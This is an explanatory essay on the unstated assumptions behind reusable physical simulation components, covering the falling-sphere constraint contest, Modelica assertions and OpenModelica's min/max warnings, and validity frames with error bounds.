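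Nine students and faculty members had two weeks to read this description and list every situation in which they might reuse the model but it would not be valid. The organisers offered a small prize for the longest list. They told the contestants to ignore numerical methods and to assume that the model would connect to others without technical problems. The organisers expected the entries to include, for example, the constraint that the body's mass stays constant.

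The contestants and some others then discussed the entries and merged them into a master list of 29 constraints. The three best contestants had found 21, 19 and 16 of them (72, 66 and 55 percent). *On the Role of Assertions for Conceptual Modeling* (King 2009), a doctoral dissertation that reworked the same problem, reports that the average contestant found less than half.

Spiegel and colleagues sorted the constraints into three groups. Nineteen are invariant, meaning they concern properties that should never change, such as the sphere being smooth, the fluid still and the ground flat. The model's builder has to guarantee these, and a user then needs to check them only once. Three are dynamic and need checking whenever the position or velocity changes. They require the sphere to move much more slowly than both sound and light, and the Reynolds number to stay between $10^{-2}$ and $10^7$.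 The remaining seven concern relations between objects. For example, the sphere must not dissolve in the fluid, heat it, or bounce when it lands.

Spiegel and colleagues also worked through two cases of reuse. In one, a golf ball breaks the smoothness constraint, because its dimples lower the Reynolds number of the turbulent transition from $4 \times 10^5$ to $4 \times 10^4$. (The model's own drag curve puts the transition for a smooth sphere at $3 \times 10^5$.) For a ball with the mass and size of a golf ball, dropped from a great height, the model predicts a final speed of about 32 metres per second. The Reynolds number is then about 90,000, which is below the transition for a smooth ball but above it for a dimpled one. A real golf ball has roughly half the predicted drag coefficient at such speeds, so it would reach about 46 metres per second. A check on the Reynolds number would not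 detect this error, because 90,000 is well within the permitted range.

The study left open whether the original model might be good enough for a golf ball, as long as the designer chose it knowingly. King rejects this, noting that the United States Golf Association regulates the number and size of dimples because they affect distance so much.

The other case is a cannon ball fired at 800 metres per second, more than twice the speed of sound. The model then needs a second dimension and a drag coefficient that also depends on the Mach number (the ball's speed divided by the speed of sound). It must also include the thinning of the air with height. Gunners in the First World War discovered the effect of thinner air when their shells flew farther at a steeper angle than the one they had thought best.

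Spiegel and colleagues state that all the other constraints remain unchanged for the cannon ball. That is doubtful, because their list includes an Earth that does not rotate, an entry they seem to have overlooked. At 45 degrees latitude, the Earth's rotation deflects a shell about 75 metres to one side during a one-minute flight at an average horizontal speed of 400 metres per second.

### Assumptions without a variable

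Automating a check depends on whether the model contains the quantities the check needs. Sorting the 29 constraints this way gives the following counts.

| Group | Checkable from the model's own quantities | About a quantity the model holds constant | No variable in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant (19) | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Dynamic (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between objects (7) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| All (29) | 8 | 4 | 17 |

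Only the three dynamic constraints were written in terms of the model's changing state. Five more depend on the sphere's mass, diameter or height, so a program could check them by comparing those values with known constants. One of these five requires the sphere to be large and heavy enough that collisions with individual molecules don't push it around. Another four constraints require the mass, diameter, density and viscosity to stay constant, but the model can't detect changes in them because it stores each as a fixed number.

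The other 17 constraints concern things the model has no variable for, such as spin, wind, temperature, surface roughness and container walls. Suppose a laboratory uses the model for a ball sinking slowly through thick oil, in a tube ten times as wide as the ball. The walls reduce the ball's speed by about 21 percent. The simulation omits this reduction without a warning because the equations do not include the tube.

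The model's author could add the tube's width as a parameter and check it. The author could also use the width to correct the drag, but that correction relies on further assumptions, for instance that the ball falls along the centre of the tube. Extending a model therefore replaces some unstated assumptions with others.

Checkable constraints also need a tolerance. Taken literally, the constraint on the Reynolds number fails for every sphere released from rest, because the sphere's Reynolds number starts at zero. A golf ball in air passes the lower limit in less than a microsecond, so this breach is harmless. Deciding which breaches are harmless requires a bound on the resulting error, of the kind Malak and Paredis proposed.

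One of the 17 constraints is that the Earth, the sphere and the fluid interact with nothing else. This excludes rain, a magnet, a string tied to the ball and every other outside influence. In a sense, anyone can complete a list by adding such a sentence, but reading it won't make a user think to look for magnets. King points out that none of the contestants named electric or magnetic forces, although the general constraint excludes them. The total of 29 therefore depends partly on how finely the compilers divided their entries.

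King relates the difficulty to the frame problem, a puzzle from artificial intelligence research. A full description of an action would have to list everything the action leaves unchanged, and that list is endless. Engineers avoid the problem by assuming that effects stay local unless someone states otherwise. For example, moving a cup does not normally change its colour, so nobody mentions colour, but this default fails if someone moves the cup into a pot of paint. Component models depend on many such defaults, and modellers have no reason to think of most of them.

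### How much the contest proves

The contest was small and informal. The paper reports nine participants but thanks ten people by name for taking part, and no replication seems to have appeared since. Participants were scored against a master list that combined everyone's entries, so a contestant could have scored 100 percent only by finding everything the others found. Everyone was almost certain to fall short, so the informative result is the size of the shortfall.

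The paper does not claim that its list is complete. If the true number of constraints were 40, the winner would have found about half. The contestants were probably also better prepared than most users of a library, since at least two of them had already published with Reynolds and Brogan on combining simulations. Specialists in fluid mechanics might have done better, but few users of a pipe model are specialists.

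A prize for the longest list also rewards exotic entries, and the authors address the objection that many of the constraints are far-fetched. In two of their examples, the uncertainty principle requires the sphere to be much larger than the Planck length, and general relativity requires it to be too light to curve space noticeably. They reply that high-energy physicists and GPS satellite engineers routinely deal with such effects, and that what seems far-fetched in science today will be routine tomorrow.

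The reply shows that these effects matter to someone, but to hardly anyone who would use this model. The Planck length is also far too small a lower limit. It is about $10^{-35}$ metres, so an atom, at $10^{-10}$ metres, would easily satisfy the constraint, though nobody should model an atom as a smooth ball with drag.

Even without the exotic entries, no one's list was complete. Removing the uncertainty principle, both kinds of relativity and the constraint that the sphere must not attract the Earth noticeably leaves 25 entries. If the winner had missed all four of those, the winning score would rise to 84 percent, but the best list that anyone produced in two weeks would still lack four ordinary constraints. A library could cover the exotic cases with a single notice for all its components, as Spiegel and colleagues suggest.

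### A catalogue built from physics

King tried to do better by deriving the assumptions instead of asking people for them. He listed the forces that can act on a body, including nuclear forces, friction, lift and the apparent forces in a rotating frame, and wrote their sum with 20 terms. He then removed 16 of them, recording a reason for each, which left the four in the equation above. Just replacing the full law of gravitation with the weight $mg$ took seven recorded assumptions, including that the Earth's mass is evenly distributed and that the fall is short compared with the Earth's radius.

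This procedure identified the electric and magnetic forces that the contestants had not named. But King acknowledges that his list is also incomplete, particularly for aerodynamics, and some gaps are easy to find. His inventory includes the force that resists permanent deformation, but the 20-term sum omits it without comment. He sets all contact forces to zero because there is only one object, but this reasoning fails once the sphere lands. The inventory also omits the history force, a drag that depends on how the body moved earlier, although this can matter for a sphere speeding up from rest in a thick liquid.

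King also wrote a program to compare a component's recorded assumptions with those of the system around it. Each assumption has a label for how the component treats it, such as "uses", "requires", "ignores" or "denies". If a ball model denies that wind affects the ball and the surrounding simulation uses wind, the program raises an alert. He demonstrated the program by comparing the falling body on Earth with variations, such as one where the Moon provides the gravity.

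The program can compare only the assumptions people have written down. When an assumption appears in neither list, King's rules treat the pair as compatible, so two models whose authors both forgot about wind would pass the comparison. The demonstration also covered only assumptions about gravity, the program accepted only exact matches, and no outside expert had reviewed the definitions it relied on.

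### Mismatched assumptions in software

Software engineers ran into this problem a decade before the falling-body contest. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe combining four existing packages into a system for designing software: a database, a graphics toolkit and two communication tools. They had the C and C++ source code for all four, and other projects had already used each package successfully. They expected the work to take six months and one person-year, but it took two years and nearly five person-years, and the resulting system was huge and slow.

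Garlan and colleagues attribute almost all of their trouble to architectural mismatch, meaning conflicting assumptions about the system as a whole. Three of the packages each contained a loop that waited for events and was designed to control the program, and the loops were incompatible. The database treated simultaneous access by two tools as a conflict, although the tools were supposed to cooperate, so the team had to write its own data-sharing mechanism.

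They sorted the assumptions into four categories, concerning the components, the connectors between them, the overall structure and the process of building the system. They write that the packages' developers were "neither lazy, stupid, nor malicious", a phrase that Spiegel and colleagues later applied to their contestants. Software engineers had no convention for documenting such assumptions.

This is one team's account of one project, so the fivefold overrun is weak evidence of how large such overruns usually are. The team discovered its mismatches because the programs would not build, ran slowly or blocked each other. But a falling-ball model applied to a ball in a tube still runs normally, so its user may never learn that an assumption failed.

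In *Architectural Mismatch* (2009), a follow-up to the 1995 article of the same main title, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom report that standard notations for recording such assumptions had since appeared but few people used them. They found more promise in specialised domains, where common rules restrict which components can exist and how they interact. A Modelica library has some of this advantage because every heat port carries the same two variables, but users cannot tell from the port whether a component's author neglected radiation.

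Experience in a field can make assumptions harder to notice. In *Issues in Enhancing Model Reuse*, Overstreet, Nance and Balci observe that modellers may not realise they have made an assumption until they have to explain the model to a newcomer. Colleagues in the same field share the assumption, so nobody needs to mention it. If this is right, an author may find more assumptions by explaining the model to an outsider, and contestants from one university will tend to miss the same ones.

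### Tests of language models

It would take little effort to use a language model as the outsider, but there seems to be no published test in which one lists the assumptions of a physical component model. One of the nearest studies, *PhysDox* (2026), tested whether language models notice physically unworkable steps in plans for measuring signals from the body. The models trailed human experts by 49.6 percentage points on the six kinds of constraint that a plan leaves most implicit, compared with 24.2 points on the six most explicit. The study attributes this to the models' tendency to accept a plan because it looks complete and professional. Twelve kinds of constraint are a small sample, but the pattern is discouraging for component models, whose documentation often looks complete too.

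Models do better at finding assumptions in computer code, if the scores are reliable. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) used 180 programming tasks with 676 implicit assumptions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.884 on a measure that combines the share of assumptions found with the share of findings that are correct. But GPT-4o had also written the answer key, a more severe form of the weakness in the falling-body contest. Two other models scored about 0.77. A method that only read the comments in the code recovered less than 18 percent of the assumptions, which suggests that programmers, or the models that write programs, document few of their assumptions unless asked.

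In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 LLMs, some released as recently as September 2026, to write programs that predict, for example, a child's risk of harm if a welfare agency does not step in. The historical records include children whom the agency did help, so a program trained on all of them underestimates the risk for children who benefited from that help. One remedy is to train only on the children who received no help, but this works only if the recorded facts account for any relevant differences between the two groups.

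Without guidance in the prompt, none of the older models' programs for child welfare or healthcare accounted for the effect of past decisions. Of the newer models' programs, 23 percent did so for child welfare and 2 percent for healthcare. When the prompt supplied the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 percent of the programs were appropriate. In these two fields, the models could therefore follow a method they were given far more reliably than they could work out that they needed it. In 57 percent of the newer models' child-welfare responses without guidance, the explanation acknowledged that past decisions affect the records, but the code did not account for this.

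None of this measures how well a language model would do if an engineer asked it directly for a list of assumptions. Spiegel and colleagues proposed the falling ball as a test for any method of finding assumptions, and it would be easy to give to a language model. However, the 29 answers were published in 2005, so a high score might only show that the model had seen them in training. A fair test would need a component whose assumptions nobody has published and a group of experts to write the answer key.

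## How Modelica checks limits during a simulation

An author who has recognised an assumption can write its limit into the code as an assertion if the model contains a variable for it. A Modelica assertion has a true-or-false condition, a message for the user, and an optional level, either warning or error. The level defaults to error.

An assertion has no effect while its condition is true. If the condition of a warning-level assertion becomes false, the tool prints the message and continues. If the condition of an error-level assertion becomes false, the tool abandons its current calculation, which may or may not end the run.

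The Modelica Association illustrates the two levels in version 3.7 of the language specification, from May 2026. Its example is a fluid whose properties come from a fitted polynomial, which is accurate between 250 and 400 K and still reasonable between 200 and 500 K. With shortened messages, the code looks like this:

```
assert(T > 250 and T < 400, "Reduced accuracy", AssertionLevel.warning);
assert(T > 200 and T < 500, "Outside usable range");
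```

At 450 K the simulation continues with a warning. At 510 K the second condition is also false, so the tool cannot include that temperature in the result.

Conditions can also compare two quantities in the model. Another example from the Modelica Association requires the upper-limit parameter to be larger than the lower-limit parameter. This catches the error when a user swaps the two, whatever the limits are for.

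### A failed check, step by step

A solver advances through time in steps. It calculates how fast the variables are changing, tries a step, and evaluates the equations at the new point. If the result is not accurate enough, it goes back and tries a shorter step. Many of the points where it evaluates the equations therefore never become part of the solution.

Suppose the fluid from the example starts at 300 K and warms towards 490 K:

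$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{490 - T}{10}, \qquad T = 490 - 190\,e^{-t/10}$$

The exact solution, on the right, never exceeds 490 K, so the fluid never leaves the usable range. But the simplest solver, Euler's method, keeps the initial rate of 19 kelvins per second for the whole step. The table shows what happens with a first trial step of 15 seconds and an error tolerance of 1 K.

| Step tried | Trial temperature | Exact temperature | Outcome |
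|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 585.0 K | 447.6 K | Error condition false; the tool abandons the evaluation |
| 7.5 s | 442.5 K | 400.3 K | Error condition true, but the result is too inaccurate |
| 1 s | 319.0 K | 318.1 K | The solver accepts the step |

The first trial fails only because the step is too long. After such a failure, the specification allows the tool to continue with another evaluation, for example with a shorter step. A solver searching for the solution of an equation can also try other values. If the tool stopped at the first false condition, it would reject a simulation in which the fluid stays within the usable range throughout.

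The second trial, at 442.5 K, breaks the warning condition, but the user should see no message because the specification suggests that tools check warnings only after the solver has accepted a step. The warning should first appear at about 7.5 seconds, when the accepted solution passes 400 K. The tool should then issue no further messages until the temperature returns to the accurate range, which never happens here because the fluid settles at 490 K.

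If the fluid warms towards 520 K instead, the exact solution reaches 500 K after 24.0 seconds. Shorter steps bring the solver closer to that moment, but it cannot step past it. After repeated attempts, the tool stops and prints the message as the cause. A run set to end after 20 seconds finishes normally because the fluid has not yet reached the limit. If an error-level condition is false in the final evaluation at the stop time, the whole analysis has failed under the specification, even though the simulation reached its end.

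### Excursions between steps

Since tools may check warnings only at accepted steps, a solver can step over a short breach. Suppose the temperature between 12 and 14 seconds follows

$$T = 401 - 3\,(t - 13)^2$$

The fluid is at 398 K at both ends of this interval, but it spends 1.15 seconds above 400 K and peaks at 401 K. Many solvers fit a polynomial through several points and can follow a parabola accurately in a single two-second step. The condition is true at both accepted points, so the user gets no warning, even though the computed solution is accurate.

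Modelica can detect such crossings. When an ordinary equation contains a comparison, such as one that opens a valve above a certain pressure, the tool halts the integration whenever the comparison changes between true and false, and narrows down when the change happened. The specification calls this an event and advises tools not to generate events for warnings, because halting and restarting the solver can slightly change the results, and a warning should not influence the simulation.

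Error-level assertions in ordinary equations have no such exemption, so a tool may search for the moment when they fail. But the search usually compares the two ends of a step, so it misses a variable that crosses the limit and returns within the step. Comparisons inside functions generally produce no events, and library authors write many fluid properties as functions.

In the example, an engineer could catch the breach by limiting the solver to steps of one second, because a window of 1.15 seconds would then always contain an accepted point. The simulation would take longer, and the engineer would need to know roughly how short a breach could be. Whether the smaller steps are worthwhile depends on the reason for the limit. A polynomial that is accurate up to 400 K is hardly worse at 401 K, but brief boiling of the water in a pump can damage it.

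### Minimum and maximum attributes

Authors can also set limits when they declare a variable. The declaration `Real x(min = 0)` means that `x` should never be negative, and `max` sets an upper limit in the same way. The specification defines these attributes through an assertion that the value lies between `min` and `max`. It gives no level for this assertion, so a violation is an error. If the author sets neither attribute, the limits are the largest positive and negative numbers the computer can represent, which exclude nothing of physical interest.

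OpenModelica, a free simulation tool, has been more lenient. Patrik (2012) asked on its forum, in *Attributes for parameters and variabels*, whether the tool used these attributes, and was told that a value outside the interval would produce a warning in a log file.

Casella, in *OMC accepts invalid nonlinear system solutions*, later showed that this can lead to a wrong result. His test model contains a variable with a minimum of zero that has to satisfy

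$$0 = 10^{-6}x + \sin(x + 0.5)$$

This equation has solutions near −0.5 and 2.64, among others, and the minimum rules out the first. Newton's method, the usual way to solve such equations, follows the function's tangent at a starting guess to where the tangent crosses zero, then repeats from there. Starting from zero, it reaches −0.546 after one iteration and −0.49997 after two. OpenModelica accepted this solution, printed a warning that $x$ was below its minimum, and reported that the simulation had "finished successfully". In the test model, $x$ is the rate at which another variable changes, so that variable fell by 0.5 per second when it should have risen by 2.64.

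Casella argued that a breach should be an error by default, with an option to ignore it for old models whose limits are wrong. Willi Braun, the developer who handled the ticket, added the option warnMinMax, which keeps breaches as warnings. He left it on by default and closed the ticket as fixed. Users can turn it off to get errors.

Even then, OpenModelica did not search for the permitted solution. A follow-up ticket in OpenModelica's tracker describes a version of the test model that includes an easier equation, whose solution is 2.65. Using a technique called homotopy, the solver could start from that solution, gradually change the easier equation into the real one, and arrive at 2.64. With warnMinMax off, the tool rejected −0.5 and stopped the run during initialization without trying homotopy. The error prevented a wrong result, but the user still had to find the permitted solution.

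OpenModelica treated parameters the same way. In the ticket *OMC accepts invalid values of parameters*, Casella gave a parameter a minimum of 2 and a value of 1, and OpenModelica ran the simulation with a warning. A tool can check a fixed parameter before it solves anything, so failed trial steps don't justify giving only a warning. Casella thought the tool should refuse to simulate such a model, but he closed the ticket once warnMinMax existed.

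Both tickets are closed, but the change left the default as it was. A test log from OpenModelica 1.25 labels a temperature below its minimum as "info", a milder label than the "warning" in an older log of the same test. Another published log, in OpenModelica's *ClaRa ClaRa.Components.MechanicalSeparation.Check.TestBalanceTank*, contains a warning that a mean temperature difference with a minimum of 0 was −3.82 at the start of the run. The negative value might indicate a modelling mistake, or just heat flowing in the opposite direction to the one the author had in mind, and the message doesn't show which.

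Whether a run stops can depend on whether a limit is written as an attribute or an explicit assertion. If a model's author uses `max` to limit a liquid to 373.15 K, OpenModelica by default logs the violation and continues the simulation at 573.15 K. An error-level assertion with the same limit would stop it.

### Why a tool might prefer warnings

There are practical reasons for the lenient default, such as avoiding misleading warnings. Bachmann, in *Eliminate missleading warnings concerning [min, max]-asserts*, reported a warning about a parameter with a minimum of 0.5, although the model's equations set it to 2. He suspected that OpenModelica checked the limit before solving the equations. According to his ticket, similar warnings appeared in most examples in the MSL's fluid library. The tracker lists the ticket as accepted, without a fix.

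Ochel found many more false warnings in *Variable outside interval wrongly reported for certain variables*, including some in an MSL example with a single tank. The tool reported that the molar mass of the fluid was 0, outside its permitted range of 0.001 to 0.25 kilograms per mole. Developers closed that ticket as fixed for version 1.16. If these false warnings had been errors, many correct library examples would not have run.

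Rounding causes similar trouble. A log in OpenModelica's *Buildings 11 Buildings.DHC.ETS.Combined.Subsystems.Validation.HeatPumpDHWTank* contains a message, 121 seconds into the run, that a control signal with a permitted range of 0 to 1 has the value 1. The signal presumably exceeded 1 by too little to show in the printed digits. With six digits, the excess is less than 0.0005 percent, which would be an absurd reason to stop the simulation of a heating system.

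These cases are a better reason to fix the checks and allow for rounding than to ignore breaches. Users who often see false warnings also learn to skip the log, where a real breach such as $x = -0.5$ appears in the same form as a false one.

Users also differ in when they expect a check. In the forum thread *When variable value bounds (min/max) are enforced*, an OpenModelica user was surprised that the parameter dialog box accepted values outside their limits. The tool's command for checking a model did not report these values either, and the limits seemed to apply only once the simulation ran. Other tools warn as soon as the user types the value, when it is easiest to correct.

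### A water tank at the limit

The temperature assertion in SimpleLiquidWater is at error level and has a lower limit of 272.15 K. Suppose a tank starts at 272.151 K, a thousandth of a kelvin above the lower limit, and cools by 2.5 thousandths of a kelvin. For each kilogram of water, that is a loss of

$$4184 \times 0.0025 \approx 10.5\ \text{joules}$$

which is about the energy needed to lift the water by one metre. The temperature is now 272.1485 K. The condition is false, no shorter step can avoid this, and the run stops.

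The model is as accurate at 272.1485 K, where the assertion stops the simulation, as it is at 272.151 K, where the assertion lets it run. It uses the same constants at both temperatures, and the properties of real water hardly change over a difference that few thermometers could measure. Water at atmospheric pressure normally freezes at 273.15 K, so a real tank at 272.151 K would probably contain ice. The assertion therefore lets the simulation run about 1 K below the freezing point, even though the model omits freezing.

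A hard limit has to lie somewhere, and the same criticism would apply to a limit at 273.15 K if the temperature ended up just below it. Using both levels would give the user a chance to notice the problem before the run stopped. The model could issue a warning below 273.15 K that real water may freeze, then an error at a temperature where the simulation has become pointless.

The message gives the temperature, the permitted range and the name of the fluid model, but not the remedy, which depends on why the tank is so cold. If the starting temperature is a typing error, the user should correct it. If the circuit contains antifreeze, the user needs a different fluid model, and if the water can really freeze, a model that includes ice. Lowering the limit to 270 K would also make the message disappear, but it would not correct the model.

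Messages can be more misleading when another fault causes the out-of-range temperature. OpenModelica's log *ModelicaTest 3.2.2 ModelicaTest.Fluid.TestComponents.Vessels.TestSimpleTank*, from a collection of tests for the MSL, records a run in which the solver had trouble 10 seconds into the run and reduced its step to about $4 \times 10^{-29}$ seconds before it gave up. The final message reports a water temperature of −1.25 × 10¹⁶ K, which is outside the permitted range.

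A temperature below 0 K is physically impossible, so the value must come from an error in the calculation. The same log contains warnings about a water level of −10⁻¹⁰ metres and a mass of about −10⁻⁷ kilograms, so the tank had probably run empty. The model calculates the temperature from the energy per kilogram, so when there is almost no water in the tank, a tiny numerical error in the energy causes a very large error in the temperature.

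The reported temperature also depends on the solver. In OpenModelica's *ModelicaTest 4.0.0 ModelicaTest.Fluid.TestComponents.Vessels.TestSimpleTank*, a different solver stopped during the same test at a step of $10^{-12}$ seconds, with a temperature of −8,934 K. The assertion correctly rejected both values, but the earlier warnings about the level and mass are a better clue to the cause than the temperature.

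An assertion message should at least identify the component and the time. Casella, in *Insufficient information about assertion violations*, tested a model with three copies of one component and got the warning "Variable x is probably too big", with no indication of which copy had triggered it or when. He also objected to the closing message "Process crashed" after an assertion had stopped a run, because it suggests a fault in the program when the check has worked as intended.

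The tracker lists this ticket as accepted but still open, though OpenModelica has since improved. Its logs from version 1.25 include the file, line, time, condition and the variable's full name. The specification now recommends that tools supply such details themselves and that authors keep their messages short. SimpleLiquidWater's message predates this advice and includes the temperature and both limits, so the newer logs contain the limits twice.

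Other modelling tools have the same problem. In *Minimum valid Temperature Error At Time 0*, a user of Simscape, a commercial tool from MathWorks, set up two gas chambers at 273.15 K with an orifice between them. The run failed at time zero because the temperature at one port was below a "minimum valid temperature". The error message named the port and the orifice, which was more detail than Casella got, but the user still could not tell what was wrong or how to fix it.

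### What a condition leaves out

An assertion can only compare quantities that the model contains, so it cannot check for wind, container walls or any other influence that the model has no variable for.

An assertion also cannot show how wrong a model is. In the official example, the polynomial's error changes very little between 399 and 401 K, but the condition changes from true to false. With two levels, an author can divide the temperatures into accurate, doubtful and unusable ones, but these labels don't give the size of the error. One simulation might stay at 401 K for a simulated year, and another might rise to 499 K. If the tool follows the recommendation to report a breach only once, both users see the same single warning. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 5 percent in the density cannot tell from the warning whether the error is 1 percent or 20.

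The code also does not show where a limit came from. The upper limit of 400 K could be the highest temperature at which somebody measured the fluid, the temperature at which the error passed a chosen tolerance, or a convenient round number. The assertion looks the same in each case, and the limit may have nothing to do with accuracy, as with the resistor's temperature check. An author can explain the choice in a comment or the documentation, but no tool requires it.

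A simulation without messages therefore shows only that the tool found no violations of the conditions in the code. This is weaker evidence than it seems if the library contains few assertions or the user's tool records some failed assertions only as log entries.

### Why assertions are still worth writing

Assertions have an advantage over written lists of assumptions because they are part of the code. Copying a component into a new project also copies its assertions, and the tool evaluates them in every simulation, even if the user never opens the documentation. The tool can check every temperature and pressure in a large model, and these checks usually take negligible time compared with solving the equations.

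Assertions can also reject solutions that are mathematically correct but physically impossible. OpenModelica's *FailureModes.NonlinearSolverFailures.NoValidInitialSolution* describes a pump that fills a reservoir through a valve. At the start of the simulation, its equations have two solutions, one with water flowing forwards through the pump and one with it flowing backwards. With a poor starting guess, the solver finds the backward flow. An assertion that the flow must be positive makes the tool discard this solution and report an error. Without the assertion, the simulation would start from the wrong flow, much as Casella's test model ran with $x = -0.5$. Changing the solver's accuracy setting would not help, because both flows solve the equations equally precisely.

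Users can also add assertions for limits that come from their own application. The Business Simulation Library's *BusinessSimulation.Converters.Special.VariableRangeAssert* (2025) is a ready-made block that raises an error if a signal goes outside a given range. For example, an engineer using a plastic clip rated to 80 °C could attach such a check to the temperature of the metal that the clip touches.

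## Validity frames: stating and measuring where a model holds

Assertions don't include the size of a model's error or the measurements that support a limit. Researchers have proposed several ways to record this information, most of them based on the experimental frame, which the simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler introduced in the early 1980s.

### Experimental frames

*Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V of Large Scale Complex Simulation* (Zeigler and Sarjoughian, 2002) defines an experimental frame as a specification of the conditions under which people observe a system or experiment with it. The same frame applies to the real system and to the model, so their results are comparable. *A Framework for Managing Conceptual Traceability in Simulation Experiments* (Mittal, Vangheluwe and Blouin, 2026) summarises the frame's three parts: a generator that supplies the inputs, an acceptor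 that monitors whether the experiment meets the desired conditions, and a transducer that observes and analyses the outputs.

For the two metal masses in the first section, the generator would set the starting temperatures to 100 °C and 0 °C. The acceptor would reject a run in which the insulation came loose and heat escaped to the room. A transducer that recorded only the final temperature would not reveal a wrong conductance, but a reading after one second would.

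Zeigler and Sarjoughian treat validity as a relation between a model, a system and a frame. Their example is a forest fire. To fight an active fire, planners enter the current fuel, wind and terrain and want a detailed map of the spread after five hours. To prevent fires, they study a larger area in less detail under many combinations of lightning, wind and rain. They may only need to know how often fire reaches a residential area with each arrangement of fire breaks. A model that predicts those frequencies accurately could still fail to produce a useful map for fighting an active fire.

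A model has replicative validity if it agrees with the system, within a tolerance, in every experiment the frame allows. Predictive validity also requires the model, once set to a state corresponding to the system's, to predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Structural validity requires the model to go through the same steps as the system, component by component. An engineer who plans to replace one component needs structural validity, because errors in two components can cancel each other out until one of them changes.

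A more restrictive frame makes it easier to find a valid model, since fewer experiments could reveal a difference between the model and the real system. Zeigler and Sarjoughian point out that a very detailed model can still be badly wrong if some of its parts work differently from the real ones.

### An error bound with conditions attached

A validity description, the formal statement that Malak and Paredis proposed, is an upper bound on a model's error over a set of conditions, which they call its context. It splits validation into three steps that different people can carry out at different times:

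1. In validity characterization, the author works out the bound and the context.
2. In compatibility assessment, the user checks whether the context covers every condition of the intended use.
3. In adequacy assessment, the user checks whether the bound is small enough.

Suppose an author states that a beam model's deflection is wrong by at most 1 millimetre for loads up to 500 newtons. A user with loads up to 600 newtons has to stop at the second step, even if the model is in fact accurate at 600. A user with loads up to 400 newtons can go on to the third step, but has to reject the model if the deflection must be correct to within half a millimetre.

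Malak and Paredis demonstrate the first step on Newton's second law, $F = ma$. They treat it as a simplification of a law in which the mass can change:

$$F = \frac{d(mv)}{dt} = m\frac{dv}{dt} + \frac{dm}{dt}\,v$$

The simple law drops the last term, so its error is the size of that term. If the rate of change of mass never exceeds $\Delta_{\dot m}$ and the speed never exceeds $\Delta_v$, then

$$|e| \le \Delta_{\dot m}\,\Delta_v$$

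Their example has a force of 10 newtons and a mass of 100 kilograms, uncertain by 10 percent. The mass changes by at most $10^{-9}$ kilograms per second (about 32 grams a year), and the speed stays below 1,000 metres per second. The error is then at most $10^{-6}$ newtons, and the acceleration lies between

$$\frac{10 - 10^{-6}}{110} \approx 0.0909 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10 + 10^{-6}}{90} \approx 0.1111\ \text{m/s}^2$$

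or 0.101 give or take 0.0101. The paper gives the margin as 0.011, which is slightly wider than necessary but safe. Almost all of it comes from the uncertain mass. The dropped term changes the acceleration by only about $10^{-8}$ metres per second squared, so a better set of scales would help the user far more than a better law of motion.

If the author widens the range in the example to let the mass change by a gram per second, the error bound rises to 1 newton, which is 10 percent of the force. Widening a context can never lower the bound, because the wider context still includes all the original conditions. Malak and Paredis therefore expect a very narrow context to fail the compatibility check often, and a very broad one to fail the adequacy check.

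### When the reference is wrong

The fuller law in this example is itself wrong for most bodies that gain or lose mass. The correct equation includes the velocity $u$ of the exchanged mass relative to the body:

$$m\frac{dv}{dt} = F + u\,\frac{dm}{dt}$$

When a truck driving at 20 metres per second leaks sand, the sand leaves with the truck's own forward speed, so $u$ is zero in the direction of travel and $F = ma$ holds exactly. The law $F = d(mv)/dt$ wrongly predicts that a leak of one kilogram per second pushes the truck forward with 20 newtons. That law is correct only if the exchanged mass is at rest relative to the ground before it joins the body or after it leaves, as with snow falling straight down into a moving wagon.

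Before a rocket leaves the pad, $v$ is zero, so the dropped term is zero too, even though the exhaust produces all the thrust. The stated bound can fail for the same reason. A body at rest that leaks $10^{-9}$ kilograms of gas per second at 3,000 metres per second experiences a thrust of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ newtons, three times the bound. To fix this, the author only has to limit $u$ instead of $v$.

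Malak and Paredis knew that their bound was relative to a second model and would include that model's errors. They discuss special relativity as a missing effect, but at 1,000 metres per second it would add only about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ newtons in their example. They don't mention the velocity of the exchanged mass, which is easy to overlook and can matter much more, so a precise formal bound can still be wrong.

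The two limits define how constant the mass has to be. Neither the speed nor the rate of change of mass appears in $F = ma$, so the user has to obtain both values from outside the model.

Any quantity the description leaves out counts as unrestricted. Malak and Paredis justify this by arguing that only a handful of variables affect any system much. But if the description omits one of them, it is false. For example, a bound for the falling ball that limited only the Reynolds number would imply the same accuracy in a narrow tube, where the walls can slow the ball by a fifth.

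They advise authors to overstate an error rather than understate it, since users cannot check it. They also warn against treating the effect of a simplification as random. A model that ignores friction is wrong in the same direction every time, so averaging many runs doesn't remove the error.

### A validity frame for a resistor

A validity frame also records the method used to establish the limits, so that others can repeat or extend the work. *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice* (Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) builds a validity frame for a resistor.

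| Part of the frame | What it records | Entry for the resistor |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | What the model should predict | The relation between voltage and current |
| Influencing factors | Surroundings outside the model's control | Ambient temperature; frequency and amplitude of the signal |
| Experiments | Setup, inputs, measurements and simulation settings | A voltage source and a current sensor at a fixed ambient temperature |
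| Validation procedure | How to compare model and reality | Raise the voltage in steps and compare the currents, within a tolerance |
| Validity conditions | The ranges that result | At 50 °C, valid from 0 to 48.1 volts |

They compared four models of a 250-ohm resistor. The simplest uses the same formula as the MSL resistor and keeps the part at the temperature of its surroundings. The second adds self-heating, the third instead adds the slight inductance and capacitance that matter at high frequencies, and the fourth includes both effects. All four have the same two electrical ports and one heat port, so an engineer can swap them freely but cannot tell from the connectors which one is adequate.

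The paper's equations for self-heating contain a slip. They define the lost power as $vi$ and then make the temperature change in proportion to $vi$ minus the lost power, which is always zero. A workable heat balance is

$$t_c K_d\,\frac{dT}{dt} = v\,i - K_d\,(T - T_{\text{amb}})$$

where $K_d$ is the heat lost to the surroundings per degree and $t_c$ is the time the resistor takes to warm up. The simulations must have used something similar, because they show the effect. At a constant voltage, the current is just below 0.39 amperes in the simple model and settles just below 0.365 in the model with self-heating, about 6 percent lower.

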